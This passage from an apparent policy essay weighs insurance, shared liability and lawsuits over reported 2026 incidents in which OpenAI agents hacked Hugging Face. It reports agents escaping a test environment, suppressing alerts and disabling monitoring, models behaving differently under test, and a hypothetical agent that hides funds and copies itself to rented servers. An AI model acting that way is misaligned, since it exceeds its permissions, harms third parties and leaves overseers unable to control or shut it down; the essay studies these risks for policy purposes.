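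*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for the harm, up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue and insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same disaster. Every developer would have to buy insurance.

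Bankruptcy already limits what companies can lose, so compulsory insurance can increase the liability they have to take into account even if it is capped. If a developer is worth $100 billion, insurance with a cap of $200 billion doubles that amount. Trout argues that raising the cap much further would mostly make companies do less, without making them more careful. Insurance also helps when a developer wrongly thinks its model is safe, because the developer has to pay the premium anyway.

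Insurers would have their own reasons to prevent accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for them to price from past claims, so Trout expects them to send specialists to study how an AI system could fail, as American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect reactors. The nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, leading to the firing of two top executives.

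Weil rejects the nuclear model. He thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but much less if it is to prevent a catastrophe. He adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe. Trout seems right that a cap does little harm if it is well above what the company could pay. But Weil's point about safety rules also counts against the inspections. Unlike reactors, some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

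The amounts are also small compared with the disasters at issue. Tran notes that Europe's Paris Convention on nuclear accidents requires at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. This €1.5 billion total would pay for a very serious accident but not a trillion-dollar one. Tran also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Trout limits his proposal to catastrophes that insurers could cover and leaves larger ones to the government, so he doesn't claim that it would deal with a takeover.

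### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making competitors pay whatever the responsible company can't, which goes further than the nuclear system. American insurers already do something similar for customers of a failed insurer. Suppose an AI disaster does $500 billion of damage and the company that caused it can pay only $200 billion. If three other companies account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk among them, they would pay $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion of the remaining $300 billion.

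Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. Friedman hopes they would share safety tools, agree on common practices and insure one another on condition that they followed those practices. A company might take more risks if it knew its rivals would help pay, so he suggests the rivals should normally pay only after the company has run out of money. But he would allow exceptions, for instance if a failing company was close to an important safety breakthrough.

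The proposal depends on how regulators measure risk. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These mostly measure a company's size, so a company that doubled its spending on monitoring might not pay any less. Rivals would also find it hard to monitor one another while guarding their own secrets. And if victims can rarely win against the company that caused the harm, as Friedman admits, the other companies have little to fear.

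### Lawsuits and inquiries after the 2026 break-ins

All the legal responses to the break-ins appeared unresolved in December 2026. They rely on different legal theories, and most seek a court order more than compensation.

| Action | Legal theory | What it seeks | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's suit against OpenAI | Unauthorised computer access, through California's unfair competition law | An order to stop the access and change unsafe practices | Pending on 9 November |
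| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance and others | A halt to developing models without outside approval, and limits on ChatGPT | Request for a temporary order pending on 9 November |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court-ordered safeguards, surrender of profits, and penalties | Filed on 16 November, with no ruling the next day |
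| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Probably unfair or deceptive practices | Information, which could lead to a case | Confirmed on 30 September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An extension of federal hacking law | Criminal and civil liability, and court orders | Still a bill on 25 November |

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue OpenAI. It may have had little to gain, since it reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, and Nvidia had agreed to buy the company. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's stance persuaded Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, that somebody else should sue. The nonprofit did so on 29 September. OpenAI called the attack serious but the lawsuit "completely without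 merit".

The nonprofit's first difficulty is showing that it was harmed, since as far as it knows, it was not hacked. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, it argues that it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to sue under the same unfair competition law because the association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

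Intent could be a bigger problem. Laws against hacking generally require someone to break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI didn't notice the attack until it was over. The nonprofit alleges, however, that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). American law tends to treat a program as its user's tool, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI therefore can't simply blame the agents, but owning the tool doesn't prove that the company meant to break in.

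California's lawsuit avoids some of these problems. The state began investigating by early September and subpoenaed OpenAI in October, while a coalition of 15 states separately demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance. He doesn't need an injured customer, because a public nuisance threatens a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. Of the theories in these cases, public nuisance comes closest to treating loss of control itself as the wrong.

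Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. The figure also doesn't mean 80 losses of control in the Singapore Consensus's sense, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

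The penalties could be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, they would owe $400,000 in total. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack counted, they would owe $88 million, which is still less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. Giving up profits could cost more, but an internal test doesn't earn any directly. The court order matters more than either payment. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure testing environments.

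Public nuisance cases can take a long time. In 2019, makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million to settle a case brought by Californian counties and cities, 19 years after it began.

Florida is seeking a faster and more drastic remedy. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September he asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. OpenAI's leaders had been calling for government action, and WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as responding that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

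Florida's request also covers privacy, because it would restrict how OpenAI collects data from children under 13. One filing therefore includes all three concerns that lawmakers usually separate. But a state court may not be able to stop work in California. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the law Florida relies on provides for orders that take effect "throughout the state", and these probably would not reach further.

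The federal inquiry is broader but less advanced. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Dickinson Wright says the FTC can act against poor data security and exaggerated claims about an AI system's safety. If an agent escaped from a company that had good security and made honest claims, the company might not have broken either rule.

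### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes how the bill would address the problem of intent. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

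Hawley describes the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", but under the bill a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if its agent shut down a hospital. Weil and Trout would make the developer pay. The bill would fit the July attack quite well, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards. Murphy has also said that executives could face prison, which would be a threat even if their company couldn't pay damages.

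Hawley told a Senate hearing that he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His bill doesn't depend on the answer, because it addresses break-ins that have already happened. He also rejected any antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together. Friedman, by contrast, suggests such an exemption so that companies can legally agree on safety measures.

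The bill's prospects look poor. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, as will an earlier one from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems.

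AI companies are also trying to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A clinic that signed such terms might have to pay for a break-in by an AI agent, even though only the developer could retrain the agent.

### Which precautions would also help against a takeover

These cases and proposals can make a badly contained agent expensive for the company running it, if someone can identify that company. Their effect on the risk of a takeover depends on what companies do to avoid paying damages.

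California's case illustrates how an automatic stop would help with both liability and loss of control. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, according to the complaint as reported by IBTimes UK, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people stepped in. A company that had to pay for such escapes would have a good reason to install an automatic stop, which could also interrupt an agent that was copying itself to other servers.

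But a more capable system might disable the stop. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Chen and Hua's model also suggests that liability for ordinary accidents would do little to encourage research on whether a well-behaved system really has the goals its developers wanted.

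Florida's demand for outside approval could in principle prevent a dangerous system from being built, which an award of damages can't do. The approvers would still have to know what a safe system looks like. The order would also apply only to OpenAI, so a rival could continue the same kind of training.

Lawsuits are much less useful once an agent has no owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent that moves money into a digital wallet only it controls and copies itself onto a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical barrier to one. Registers that link agents to their owners are under development, but an agent trying to escape would have no reason to sign up. Investigators might still trace the model to its developer, who would have to pay under strict liability. If thieves had stolen the model,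 or someone had altered a freely available one, there might be nobody within reach to sue. In either case the agent would still be running, and a court order against a company that no longer controlled it could not shut it down.
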